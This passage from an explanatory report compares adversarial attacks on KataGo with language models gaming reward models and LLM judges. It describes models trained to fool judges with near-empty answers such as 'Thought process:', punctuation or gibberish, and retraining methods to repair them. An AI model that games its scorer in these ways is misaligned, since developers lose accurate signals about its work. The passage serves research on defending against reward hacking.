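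KataGo learned to beat each adversary quite easily, but it didn't learn the general idea of a ring, which people can explain to a beginner. Changing the size of the ring or the stones inside it was enough to make the attack work again. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to beat them, so Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to generate many different attacks with less computing.

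KataGo's *Extra Networks* mentions that training to fix blind spots continued through 2025. In August 2026, KataGo's developers released transformer networks, which misread complicated fights less often, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*. That is an improvement for ordinary analysis, but Tseng and colleagues' results give little reason to expect a transformer alone to stop an adversary. Nobody appears to have published a test in which a strong Go program held out against newly trained adversaries.

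### A model in training as the opponent

These attacks need an opponent who is trying to exploit the program, and most people who ask a language model a question aren't trying to fool it. The Go results still matter outside security, because a language model being trained on a reward model does much the same thing as the adversary. It tries many answers against a fixed scorer and learns to repeat whatever scores well, without anyone intending to exploit the scorer.

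Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a case of this in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a model to answer questions, with a much larger model as the judge. The judge was given each question, the model's answer and a correct reference answer, and had to decide whether the two answers agreed. During training, the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). The model had learned to write only an opening phrase, such as "Thought process:", which the judge consistently accepted as correct.

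Zhao and colleagues then tried ten nearly empty answers on other judges. Two large open models accepted "Thought process:" for 60–90% of the questions, and GPT-4o accepted answers consisting only of punctuation for up to 35%. Larger judges were often more vulnerable, and having the judge reason before deciding didn't reliably help. Leaving the question out of the judge's instructions substantially reduced the problem.

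For a more lasting repair, they took 20,000 answers, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. Judges trained on the combined data accepted almost none of the ten test answers, which were not among the new examples, and still agreed well with people's verdicts on ordinary answers. But the ten answers were a fixed set, and KataGo also learned to beat a fixed adversary.

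### Searching for answers that a reward model overrates

Developers don't have to wait for training to go wrong. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model specifically to find bad answers with high scores. Since people can't check every answer during training, they used a second reward model as a rough check. If $r_1$ is the score from the reward model under attack and $r_2$ the score from the second one, the searcher earns

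$$r_1 - \lambda r_2$$

as long as $r_1$ is above the average for ordinary answers to that question. Otherwise it gets a much lower reward. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the searcher should look for answers that the second model dislikes. With $\lambda = 2$ and an average score of 0, the rewards might be:

| Answer | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Searcher's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good answer | 1.5 | 1.2 | −0.9 |
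| Nonsense that only the first model overrates | 1.0 | −2.0 | 5.0 |
| Nonsense that both models overrate | 2.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 |

The searcher therefore learns to write the second kind of answer. Its training doesn't reward finding the third kind, a limitation that Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge.

They attacked three leading reward models and counted an attack as successful if the reward model scored the searcher's answer above one that human judges considered better. The success rates were 100%, 83% and 79%. One reward model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the question, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

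Bukharin and colleagues also trained a language model on each reward model in the ordinary way, but for three times as long as was useful. The language models' answers counted as successful attacks only 18–24% of the time. Ordinary training therefore finds these faults less reliably than a dedicated search, so the objection about opponents is partly right. But ordinary training still finds some of them, which is one source of the over-optimisation described in section 4.

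To repair a reward model, the researchers added about 1,000 pairs of answers to its training data and retrained it. In each pair, an ordinary answer was marked as better than one of the searcher's answers. They then searched for new faults and retrained the model again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Language models trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before. The procedure took about three times as much computing as ordinary training. Adding many more of the searcher's answers made the results worse, perhaps because those answers were too similar to each other.

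*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses a related method, in which the reward model itself guides the search for its errors. Retraining on these errors made two reward models more robust, on average, to altered answers.

### Faults that the repair didn't include

The Go results make it important to test a repaired judge on new attacks. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, did this with AI judges that compare an answer with a reference. They searched for short texts that a judge would accept in place of a real answer, retrained the judge on some of them, and tested it on others that they had found using different families of models. The table shows the share of questions for which at least one text in the set fooled the judge:

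| Judge | Test texts | Before repair | Simple retraining | Balanced retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omni-Judge | Used in repair | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Omni-Judge | New | 30.4% | 32.3% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | Used in repair | 99.4% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | New | 98.3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Simple retraining repaired Qwen3-30B almost completely. In Omni-Judge, it removed the known faults but none of the new ones, so a developer who tested only for the known faults would have thought the repair was perfect.

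The difference came from the training texts. For Omni-Judge, 230 of the 265 texts belonged to two kinds. Li and colleagues sorted the texts into nine kinds and gave each kind equal weight, much as Gomboc and colleagues had balanced the grades in their chess sample. This lowered the failure rate on new texts to 10%. When they later collected 3,954 more texts, the rate was about 12%.

These figures overstate the danger in normal use because each text replaced the whole answer. When the researchers instead added the texts to the end of a wrong solution, the texts fooled Omni-Judge 58% of the time and the Qwen judges at most 23% of the time.

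Li and colleagues also tested whether a model in training would find the faults by itself. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B as the judge, ten times with the original judge and ten times with the repaired one. They counted a run as a failure if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000. Five of the ten runs with the original judge failed, and none failed after the repair. The trained model's accuracy on the problems rose from 15.4% to 19.0%.

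Most of the wrong answers that the original judge accepted were empty. The repaired judge rejected nearly all of these, although Li and colleagues' search had not targeted them. With the repaired judge, the answers still became very short in two of the ten runs.

This is a better outcome than in Go, but the tests were easier. The small model trained for only 500 steps, while the adversaries that broke KataGo's defences trained for hundreds of GPU-days or more. A reward model may not have to withstand an attack of that size, though. It only has to hold up until the developer stops training, whereas anyone can attack a published Go program for as long as people use it.

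Faults in a reward model are also harder to recognise, because somebody has to decide whether a strange answer with a high score is bad. This was easy for Zhao and colleagues and for Li and colleagues, whose questions had reference answers. Bukharin and colleagues relied on a second reward model during the search and had four people judge a sample of 50 answers for each method. This approach will miss a persuasive but wrong answer if the second model gives it a high score and the judges approve of it.
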